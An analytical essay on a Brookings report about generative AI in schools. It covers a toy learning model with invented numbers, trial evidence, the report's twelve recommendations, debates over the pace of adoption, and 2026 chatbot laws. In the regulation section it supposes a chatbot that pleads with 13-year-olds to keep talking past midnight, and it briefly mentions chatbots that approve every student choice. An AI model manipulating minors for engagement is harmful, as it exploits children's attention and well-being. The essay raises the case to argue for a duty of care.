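A small model shows how much depends on the size of the harm. All its numbers are invented. Let *T* be what a pupil learns in a year from teaching without AI, *B* what an AI tool would add if using it did her no harm, and *r* the share of her capacity to learn that she retains while using AI. Then:

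learning with AI = *r* × (*T* + *B*)

She learns more with AI than without it if *r* is greater than *T* ÷ (*T* + *B*). The table assumes that the tool would add 20 points for every pupil.

| Pupil | Without AI | With AI, 90% of capacity retained | With AI, 70% retained | AI helps if she retains more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good teachers | 100 | 108 | 84 | 83% |
| Overcrowded class | 20 | 36 | 28 | 50% |
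| No teacher | 0 | 18 | 14 | 0% |

At 70%, the tool does the same damage to all three pupils, but on balance it harms the first and helps the other two, because the first has good teachers and therefore much more to lose.

In the model, the claim that AI's harms weaken everything else a child learns matters more than the claim that they block AI's benefits. At 70%, the pupil with good teachers loses 30 of the 100 points she would have learned from her teachers, but only 6 of the 20 points that AI could have added.

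Real pupils are more complicated. For example, a girl without a teacher may gain less from the tool because she has no one to correct its mistakes. Nobody has measured *r* for any child.

### Benefits that reach children through teachers

Pupils need attention and some trust in the teacher to learn from any worksheet, including one the teacher has improved with AI, so in that sense the first premise holds. But the teacher's use of AI does not weaken the pupils' thinking. If they are losing capacity, the cause is something else, such as the chatbots they use at home. A school can keep the worksheets and discourage the chatbots, so it does not have to accept the harm to get the benefit.

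Winthrop partly concedes this. She told Allison, in *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back. (Rebecca Winthrop, Brookings)*, that the study looked at students, learning and development, not "AI in back-office work". That limit is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the report's inclusion of saving teachers time as a benefit. In September, Brookings wrote that many of the most successful uses involve adults using AI to support students. One Dutch project, for example, is an early warning system for primary pupils who may struggle with handwriting.

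Teachers' use of generative AI can still damage students' trust, especially if teachers hide it, but this is a much smaller problem than children losing their ability to think.

The first premise is weakest for some accessibility tools. Winthrop told Vilcarino that children with aphasia, a disorder that impairs communication, can now speak in class using a synthetic copy of their own voice. This makes it easier for them to form relationships, and they don't need to have relationships already to benefit.

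### Whether most use does harm

The premise that present use weakens children's abilities is well supported for children who get answers from a general-purpose chatbot instead of practising. The losses in the Turkish trial and among the Chinese pupils are consistent with this. The evidence is much weaker for children's use as a whole, because surveys do not separate narrow from wide use and nearly half of American teenagers had not used a chatbot for schoolwork.

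AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part III* notes that the report's section on risks has the subtitle "AI Can Diminish Learning if Overused With No Guardrails". This wording is more cautious than the report's verdict, because it is a claim about what overuse can do. A verdict on current use also requires evidence that overuse is common.

Heavy use by some pupils may hurt others. Winthrop described to Allison a high school student who did not use AI but whose classmates did. The teacher concluded from their work that the class understood the material, so she sped up. The student fell behind and felt pressure to use AI to catch up. If this happens often, a minority of heavy users could lower the quality of teaching for everyone. This is one student's account, which Winthrop had heard on a podcast.

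Narrow use may not be safe either. Estonia's AI Leap programme gave students in grades 11 and 12 a version of ChatGPT built to support reasoning, not just supply answers. Brookings reports that after a year, 73.4% of teachers agreed that students could produce high-quality work but could not explain the reasoning behind it. Many students said they now asked AI before asking a teacher, and some worried about losing practice in communicating and solving problems together.

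These results would extend the premise to carefully designed tools, but the teachers' answers don't show which tool the students used. Estonian teenagers can use ordinary ChatGPT at home, and teachers might have given similar answers before the programme began. The finding that students turn to teachers less often is more worrying, because even a tool that never gives students the answer could have that effect.

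### A diagnosis and a forecast

Brookings presents the verdict as a forecast in its slides, which describe the study as one of potential outcomes "if AI deployment continues its current course". Winthrop, however, told Allison that cognitive stunting and the loss of trust are "already in full swing". Yet in May she had written for Brookings that the early evidence "raises legitimate concerns", and had asked whether existing tests could detect stunting at all. If they can't, nobody can know whether it is in full swing.

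The forecast is the more defensible version of the argument, and the model shows why it could be right even if early results look good. Suppose the pupil with good teachers retains 90% of her capacity in the first year of using AI, 81% in the second and 73% in the third. She would learn 108 points, then 97, then 87, compared with 100 a year without AI. A one-year trial would therefore find a benefit. She would still be ahead after two years, with 205 points to 200, but behind after three, with 293 to 300.

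Early success with AI cannot refute the report's forecast that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the report gives no date or measure by which to judge it. The forecast also assumes that children will keep using AI much as they did in 2025, so only children who do can test it. If governments restrict chatbots and children's thinking does not suffer, that would not refute the forecast, because the warning may have worked.

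Researchers could spend several years following children who use general-purpose chatbots heavily and similar children who don't, and test their reasoning without AI. If the heavy users kept pace in reasoning and in their friendships, the forecast of harm would be wrong.

Researchers could also test the claim that AI's harms keep pupils from getting its benefits. They could take 800 pupils who use chatbots heavily and limit chatbot use for a random half of them for a year. They would then give a random half of each group a good AI tutor for a term. If the tutor raised test scores by 10 points for pupils whose use had been limited and by 4 for the rest, unrestricted use would have made the tutor less useful, as Brookings predicts. If it raised scores by 10 points in both groups, that would be evidence against this part of the argument, although the heavy users might still have learned less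 overall.

### One verdict for many tools and countries

Brookings's verdict that the risks outweigh the benefits covers seven kinds of generative AI, from teachers' planning tools and assistive technology to chatbots and companion platforms. A single verdict on such different products seems odd, as it would for seven kinds of medicine, some of which help most patients while others are mainly dangerous.

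Brookings has two replies. The first is that children mix the uses. In the notes to its slides, Brookings describes them moving between learning, communication and entertainment, often on the same platform and in the same session. A parent who lets a child use a chatbot for maths can't easily stop the child from using it as a friend. This is a good reason to judge all the uses of a general-purpose chatbot together, but not to include a teacher's lesson planner in that judgement.

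The other reply distinguishes narrow from wide use of AI. Winthrop told Allison that schools have to "shut down wide AI use" for children under 18 and use narrow AI to help them prosper. If that is the advice, the verdict is about wide use, and the report would have been clearer if its headline had said so.

The report's conclusion also covers all countries, although what children would have without AI differs enormously between them. An estimated 250 million young people lack reliable access to educational content, according to Piedmont Exedra. Many of them are more like the pupil in the model who has no teacher than the one who has good teachers.

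Brookings partly anticipates this in its summary, where it limits the diminished outcome to people who can use AI regularly and counts wider access as part of the enriched outcome. But its final verdict does not distinguish between people who have regular access and those who do not. A ministry in a country with few trained teachers could reasonably accept all the evidence of harm from richer countries and still conclude that AI would help its own pupils.

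### Future benefits

In his review for the National Education Policy Center, Penuel objected that the report does not settle whether future benefits could outweigh the current risks. For a school leader deciding whether to invest in AI, the future balance of benefits and risks matters more than the balance in 2025.

In the model, the balance could change in two ways. If the pupil with good teachers retains only 70% of her capacity, the tool would have to add about 43 points instead of 20 to make up for the loss. Or better habits or design could raise the share she retains above 83%, which would be enough even if the tool still added only 20 points. Better AI could add more points but make it harder for her to retain her capacity, because a more capable chatbot is also more tempting to copy from.

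The Brookings report answers that nobody, including AI's creators, can predict the technology's dangers or benefits with complete accuracy. That is true, but if the uncertainty is too great to judge future benefits, the forecast of harm should be tentative too.

### Critics who think the harm cannot be fixed

Other critics agree that the risks outweigh the benefits but reject the report's optimism. In *AI risks outweigh benefits in schools* (2026), a blogger doubts that anyone can harness AI effectively to advance education, and objects to the destruction involved in building it "even before a child lays a finger on a screen". The blogger also disputes the benefits for teachers, arguing that schools hire professionals to plan lessons and give feedback. However, the English trials found time savings without an obvious loss of quality, which is evidence against rejecting AI in planning altogether.

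*AI Reports and Their Tricks* asks what evidence there is that well-designed AI tools exist, since some things "can be done, but never well". Trials now provide some, because pupils with certain AI tutors have learned more than those without. The post also compares AI to the ball used at the 2010 football World Cup, which flew unpredictably and forced players to change how they played. This point is harder to answer, because a new tool can change what happens around it however carefully someone uses it. The Estonian students who stopped going to their teachers first may be an example.

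*AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*, by a high school English teacher, calls the report's proposed solutions "wildly optimistic" without revolutionary change, mainly because technology companies have the money and influence to resist regulation. The report also calls for school reform but says that AI should not drive it. fitzyhistory, who doubts the schools rather than the companies, asks what else would drive reform when decades of appeals have failed.

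Brookings replies that AI gives schools a strong motivation to reform, and that educational uses of the technology are still new enough for governments and schools to shape. It also describes children's core learning capacities as skills that can be taught, improve with practice and keep developing into early adulthood. That makes recovery plausible, but it also weakens the premise that damage to these capacities outweighs everything else, because a loss that a child can make up in a year is much less serious than a permanent one.

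The English teacher's classroom gives some grounds for hope. The teacher explains to students how shortcuts interrupt learning, restricts laptops and has them write every essay in class on paper. The teacher estimates that about three-quarters of them seem to have understood the point about shortcuts. These measures needed no new regulation, but they can't control how students use chatbots at home.

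## The recommendations and the dispute over how fast schools should adopt AI

Burns and colleagues made twelve recommendations, grouped under three pillars, for changing the course they think AI is on. "Prosper" covers how children learn, "Prepare" covers the knowledge and plans that schools need, and "Protect" covers children's safety, privacy and well-being. The examples in this table come from a March 2026 brief in which Brookings set out the recommendations again.

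| Pillar | Recommendation | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Prosper | 1. Change what students do in school | Debates in which students switch sides midway |
| | 2. Design AI tools with teachers, students and parents | A Dutch lab shared by schools, researchers and companies |
| | 3. Use tools that "teach, not tell" | A writing tutor that asks for the student's own critique first |
| | 4. Study children's learning and development | Research that continues after a project's funding ends |
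| Prepare | 5. Teach AI literacy to children and adults | At least eight hours of AI lessons a year in China |
| | 6. Train teachers to teach with AI | Courses for new and serving teachers in Singapore |
| | 7. Set out a clear vision for ethical use | Washington State's rule that AI use starts and ends with human thought |
| | 8. Find new ways to pay for access | A 50% discount on internet access for South African schools |
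| Protect | 9. Stop designing for compulsive use | Time limits that students help to set |
| | 10. Regulate educational AI | A legal duty of care for technology companies |
| | 11. Buy technology that protects students | An audit of every supplier and digital tool |
| | 12. Help families manage AI at home | Forums where students explain the school's tools to parents |

### Who is supposed to act

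Penuel objected that this list is hard to act on. In its summary of the review, published on 12 March 2026, the National Education Policy Center wrote that decision makers get many recommendations but "minimal guidance" on how to evaluate them or carry them out, and little clarity about who should do so.

The Brookings brief, dated the same month, has a table that assigns leading and supporting roles in the work to eight groups: governments, funders, technology companies, education systems, civil society organisations, families, researchers and students. Brookings adds that the roles may differ by country.

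This answers only part of the objection. A minister can see where Brookings expects governments to lead, but not what to do first, what it would cost or how to tell whether it had worked. The twelve recommendations break down into 44 "key actions", and Brookings encourages everyone to choose at least one recommendation, preferably several. Every school could follow that advice by holding forums for parents, but children would be little safer if no company chose to test its chatbot for safety.

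### Schoolwork worth doing without a chatbot

The first recommendation is to replace tasks that students complete only for a mark. Brookings asks teachers to identify the parts of their teaching most vulnerable to automation, then decide where AI can support students and where students need to talk to one another, make ethical judgements or find their own voice.

Maya's teacher could introduce the topic of her monthly history essay with a debate about the causes of a war, and have pupils change sides halfway through. Maya could still ask a chatbot for arguments the night before, but in the debate she would have to answer objections she had not seen, then attack the case she had just made. If she wrote her essay in class the next day, she would have something to say, and she could ask AI to criticise the draft afterwards.

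Brookings gives examples for other ages and subjects. Young children can read to a partner, who has to listen without interrupting and then ask a question. This exercises self-control, attention and working memory. A biology class on gene editing can debate its ethics using utilitarian or Stoic ideas. In a project to improve a local park, students can have AI map the vegetation but must do the civic work themselves.

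A chatbot cannot easily do most of these tasks for a student, which is an advantage over the take-home essay. It is less clear that students who can use AI rely on it less when the work is interesting. Brookings supports the recommendation with general research on motivation and learning, not with a trial comparing students' AI use across different kinds of assignments.

The reform also takes a lot of lesson time. Thirty pupils can write an essay at home in one evening, but a debate in which all of them speak could take a week of lessons. If the final exam mainly tests recall, a teacher who spends that week on a debate risks her pupils' grades. Brookings urges schools to resist narrow teaching tied to high-stakes tests, but most teachers have no say over those tests.

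### Tools that "teach, not tell"

The third recommendation is mainly for technology companies. A chatbot normally produces a complete answer in one step, and Brookings describes four ways to change this:

- **Antagonistic design:** the AI challenges and disagrees with the student instead of approving every choice.
- **Progressive disclosure:** it gives essential information first and adds more as the student progresses or asks.
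- **Explainable AI:** it shows how it reached an answer, so that the student can judge whether to trust it.
- **Cognitive forcing:** it makes the student think before it helps, for example by asking her to name three weaknesses in her essay.

These designs would not all protect learning equally well. Brookings illustrates explainable AI with a maths platform that, when asked for 15 + 27, shows that 15 + 20 = 35 and 35 + 7 = 42 instead of just answering 42. The steps help a child who wants to understand, but she can still copy the full solution. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the ordinary chatbot could also get worked solutions, and they did worse in the exam. A platform that shows the steps is therefore still telling the pupil the solution unless she has to supply some of them.

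Cognitive forcing is closer to the hint-giving tutors that did no harm or raised scores in trials. But a student in a hurry can type a token answer like "spelling, grammar, ending" to get the feedback, or switch to a chatbot that answers straight away. A company that makes its product more demanding may lose students to competitors, so this recommendation probably depends on the recommendations on regulation and on what schools allow.

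Brookings also wants teachers to help design the tools. One engineer told its researchers, "We know how technology works, but we don't know how kids work." Teachers complained that AI was "being done to us, not with us". Brookings's most detailed example of a better model is the National Education Lab AI (NOLAI) at Radboud University in the Netherlands, where teachers, school leaders, researchers and companies choose the questions together, build prototypes, test them in schools and publish what they find. The Dutch government is funding the lab from 2022 to 2032, so it can plan beyond a single product or school year.

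### Design against compulsive use

Many companies measure success by how long people stay on their platforms. According to Brookings, social media companies earned $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to children under 18. A company paid this way earns no more from an hour a teenager spends learning to cook than from an hour spent learning about self-harm.

Companies that sell to schools can have the same problem. The head of one told Brookings that adding AI to its product had nearly halved the time teachers needed to write administrative reports. The company's board then criticised the resulting fall in "user engagement".

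Brookings wants investors to reward usefulness, governments to set safety standards, and companies to test products before release. Some tests would cover ordinary use, while in others, known as red teaming, specialists would deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Companies could also add breaks, watch for signs of social withdrawal, and let students help draft default time limits.

Usefulness is much harder to measure than minutes of use, because a company can count minutes automatically but needs something like a trial to know whether a child learned anything. Rewarding less use would not work either, because pupils in several tutoring trials used the tool too little to benefit. Tutors need to be used more and companions less, which is a good reason to set different standards for them.

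### Regulation and purchasing rules

Brookings lists several ways for governments to regulate educational AI, without choosing between them. One is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot pleads with 13-year-olds to stay when they say goodnight, and that many then talk past midnight. Under a duty of care, the company would have to change the design or risk liability, even though no law mentions pleading chatbots.

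A general duty can cover features that legislators never imagined. However, companies and courts may disagree about what was foreseeable, especially while there is so little research on children and chatbots. Regulation by design is more specific because it requires particular product features, such as strict default privacy settings. Compliance is easier to check, but a detailed rule can become outdated when the product changes.

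Governments could also have independent auditors test products against minimum standards. Brookings suggests that in the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology could oversee the audits, and the federal government could refuse to fund purchases of products that have not passed. The brief raises the possibility of studying general-purpose chatbots and companions the way regulators study new drugs, with trials and public warnings about proven harms.

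School systems can set conditions for suppliers without waiting for a new law. A large district could refuse to sign a contract unless the company collects only the data it needs, applies the strictest privacy settings by default and lets the school delete its records. Brookings also recommends a full audit of existing tools as a "no regret" action, one that is worthwhile however AI develops. After an audit, the district would know what data a supplier had held if there were a breach.

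Schools that rely on certificates should check what they cover. The sample criteria Brookings gives for Digital Promise's certification cover privacy, bias, labelling and human control but not evidence of learning, so a product could meet them without helping students learn. The Southern Regional Education Board's checklist does include whether a tool has been proven effective. Purchasing rules cover only what schools buy, and much of the use that worries Brookings happens on children's own phones.

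### National AI literacy guidelines

AI literacy means knowing how AI works, where it fails and how to use it. Brookings reports that China requires at least eight hours of AI education a year from the age of six. Younger children learn to recognise AI, and older students use it to create things and solve problems. Singapore spreads the subject across the curriculum. Estonia also has national guidelines, and so does India, even though Indian states run much of their own schooling.

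Brookings prefers national guidelines because otherwise a child's AI education depends on where she lives. It also stresses that the lessons need little screen time and can begin with offline play. For example, a class can learn why a chatbot invents facts by taking turns guessing the next word of a sentence. Whether six-year-olds should learn about AI is therefore a separate question from whether they should use it, though people often confuse the two.

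The PISA 2025 results gave little evidence that such lessons protect learning. Clear rules may also increase AI use. Brookings cites studies in which teachers and students were more likely to use AI where their school or university had a policy on it.

### "Go slow to go fast"

In January, Winthrop told Education Week about a Connecticut superintendent whose motto was "go slow to go fast", meaning that schools should first work out how AI helps and how to reduce its risks. By September, Winthrop was giving schools the same advice and argued in a Brookings commentary that evidence from the field supports it.

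The history of educational technology gives this position some support. Justin Reich, who studies it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has never found a school system that quickly adopted a new digital technology and saw lasting benefits for students, according to his essay *What past education technology failures can teach us about the future*, carried by AM 920 The Answer. For instance, the first districts to encourage phones in class did not prepare students better than more cautious districts did.

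This evidence suggests that schools lose little by waiting, but not that waiting improves the eventual result. It is also about earlier technologies, none of which could do a student's homework. Schools that adopt AI slowly still have to deal with the AI their students already use.

In Edutopia's *Justin Reich on Making Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*, Reich advises schools to run short trials with selected teachers or students and look closely at the effect on their thinking and work. A school that wants better reading scores might try an AI tool in a few classes, without changing how everyone else learns to read.

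Winthrop (2026), in *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils*, also proposes councils that would give students a say in decisions about AI. In the recommendations brief, Brookings describes councils that help write a district's AI policy, vet products before the district buys them and publish what they learn for others. Students could warn adults about a workaround months before it showed up in marks. But the students who volunteer may be the keenest on AI or the most opposed to it, and a council that can only advise may not affect what the district buys.

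Winthrop gives reasons to slow down, but the motto's second half, "go fast", is weak without a condition for speeding up. A district could set one in advance, for example by agreeing to extend an AI maths tutor from five classes to fifty if, over a year, pupils' scores rise on tests taken without it and they still go to their teachers for help. Without such a condition, supporters of AI could fairly suspect that a pause will never end, and opponents could fairly suspect that it will end regardless of the results.

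### The case for moving faster

US federal policy has favoured adoption since April 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI education. The order set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and directed the Education Department to prioritise AI in teacher-training grants. In July 2025 the department told schools they could spend existing federal grants on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and career advice. None of this requires schools to use AI, because states and districts control most decisions about teaching.

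Keith Krueger, who heads CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, called the Brookings report thoughtful but drew a more urgent conclusion from it. In *From Risk to Readiness*, he argues that "no school ban will stop the risks already emerging", so school systems have to lead on how children use AI. The students who switched to Snapchat's AI after their school banned ChatGPT support his point. Teachers also cannot show students how to check an AI's answers if the students have to hide that they use it.

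The Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a research group, thinks most schools are not ambitious enough. In a brief based on interviews, CRPE (2026) reports that districts tend to want short-term efficiency, while leaders in other industries use AI to rethink their basic processes. One interviewee said that schools ask how AI can help teach seventh-grade maths when they could ask whether there should "even be seventh-grade math". CRPE's *Reimagining Learning for the Age of AI* recommends that students use AI to explore ideas and create products and even companies, often working together.

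CRPE and Brookings agree more than this suggests. Both want to replace routine assignments with projects, and both value judgement and collaboration. But CRPE would have students use AI as part of the redesign, whereas Brookings wants better teaching in place first. The experiments give some support to Brookings' position, at least for children who have not yet learned the skill that the AI would perform. The claim that pupils need AI now for future jobs is weaker for young children, because chatbots will have changed many times before a seven-year-old starts work.

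Estonia is an example of fast adoption without open access. Its AI Leap programme planned to begin in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper secondary students and 3,000 teachers, a rapid start for a country of 1.4 million people. But the programme is limited to older teenagers, trains their teachers, uses a version of ChatGPT that supports reasoning, and includes a trial. It is uncertain whether these precautions are sufficient, because Estonian teachers reported after the first year that they had students who could not explain their own work.

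### Pauses and bans for younger children

One argument for keeping chatbots away from younger children is that they may not yet have learned to do the work themselves. A 17-year-old who uses AI for an essay has usually written some without it, but a nine-year-old may never have written a whole page. Younger children also know less, so they are less likely to catch a chatbot's errors, and they lose little by waiting until 14 to start using one.

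China has applied this reasoning across a large school system. In May 2025 its education ministry said that primary pupils should not independently use tools that generate open-ended content, but allowed more use as pupils get older. Schools also teach these pupils about AI, so restricting its use does not have to leave them ignorant of it.

The year-long moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles put a pause into practice in two of the largest American school districts. A year gives officials time to review products and consult parents, but it is probably too short to show how the pause affects learning, because the losses among Chinese pupils took longer to emerge fully. Students can also keep using chatbots at home, so officials who want to know whether the pause helped would need to record home use and test students without AI, both before the pause starts and some time after it ends.

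A blanket ban could also do harm, because a pupil who speaks through a synthetic copy of her own voice would lose far more than a classmate who has to write her own summary. Even most supporters of a slowdown, including Winthrop, therefore want exceptions for assistive technology and translation.

### Unions and districts

Teachers' unions have taken different positions. Daniel Kebede, general secretary of Britain's National Education Union, welcomed the report as "in-depth and timely", according to EdCentral's *Brookings Institute report on AI details the current benefits and risks*. The Alberta Teachers' Association wants to keep AI that simulates friendship or counselling out of schools.

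The American Federation of Teachers has chosen to work with the AI industry. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic pledged $23 million for the union's National Academy for AI Instruction in New York, which offers free training to teachers and school staff. The union said it hoped to reach 400,000 educators in five years, which works out to less than $60 of the pledged money per educator. Even a short free course could be valuable to a teacher whose district provides no training.

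The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest, because the funders sell AI and want teachers to use it. Brookings reports that union leaders share control and that the academy also introduces tools from other companies. These safeguards help prevent the academy from favouring one product, but they do less to ensure that teachers are told when not to use AI. Brookings also lists the academy, along with the Dutch lab NOLAI, as a place where teachers and companies design tools together, although most of the academy's work it describes is training. The Dutch government funds NOLAI, so the lab depends less on any company's goodwill.

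Districts also disagree about how fast to adopt AI. Winthrop told Education Week about a Pennsylvania superintendent who was resisting AI and going "back to all primary sources". Leaders of another district, GCPS, explained in EdNC, a North Carolina education news site, that they prefer to introduce AI "over years, not months" while staff volunteers study the tools. They point to their experience with unlimited screen time and smartphones, which they allowed and now regret.

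### Laws that took effect in 2026

Governments have regulated companion chatbots more directly than AI in lessons. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Because this definition depends on what a system can do, it may also cover general-purpose chatbots that aren't sold as companions.

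The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, such as referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable steps to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. It must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how often they have referred users to crisis services.

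The right to sue gives companies a financial reason to comply, but some of the protections are weak. A reminder after three hours would not reach the average Character.AI user, who spent about half that long on the app each day in 2024. The rules for minors also do little for a child who has convinced the company that she is an adult. In the same month, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that the bill might lead to a total ban for minors.

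Australia relies more on age checks. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companies to keep children from sexual and self-harm content, including in conversations with AI companions, with a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. Age checks make it harder for children to lie about their age, but may require adults to hand over more personal data. In the United States, Brookings points to a 2025 Vermont law that prohibits designs that predictably cause minors emotional harm or compulsive use. This law is closer to the duty of care Brookings recommends.

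Laws on AI in schools mostly require someone to write a policy. Ohio gave every public school district until 1 July 2026 to adopt one. A 2024 California law set up a working group to draft a model policy for the state's schools. The group must include teachers and other school staff. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the policy should reflect research and avoid harm to students' critical thinking, writing and creativity. These laws make pupils more likely to know what their school permits, but they let local officials decide how fast to adopt AI.

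### Proposals for California's secondary schools

California has tried several of these approaches at once. The state agreed with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft to give more than two million students AI tools and training, free to schools, according to KERO's *New AI Initiative Aims to Prepare Students for the Workforce*. Its largest district, Los Angeles, has since paused student use. Getting Down to Facts' *Artificial Intelligence, Learning, and the Future of California Schools* finds that schools across the state are deciding on teaching, privacy and purchasing without strong shared guidance.

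Brookings applied its ideas to California in November 2026. *Redesigning California's education systems for an AI world* (2026) proposes four moves to prepare young people for an uncertain future and calls the redesign of secondary schools "essential". Like the first of the January report's twelve recommendations, it focuses more on what school is for than on which chatbot to permit.

Such a redesign could start, for example, with college and career requirements. In early December, LAist's *California must redefine college, career readiness in age of AI, report says* (2026) covered a call for the state to ensure that these requirements prepare students for work that AI is changing. To be eligible for California's public universities, students generally need 15 year-long courses in set subjects, so a school has little room for a long community project unless it counts towards one of those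 courses.

Changing the requirements would therefore remove an obstacle that individual teachers cannot. But it would be slow, because universities, the state and hundreds of districts would have to adjust. A student who started high school in 2026 might graduate before much had changed, although her teachers can move some of her essays into the classroom this term.
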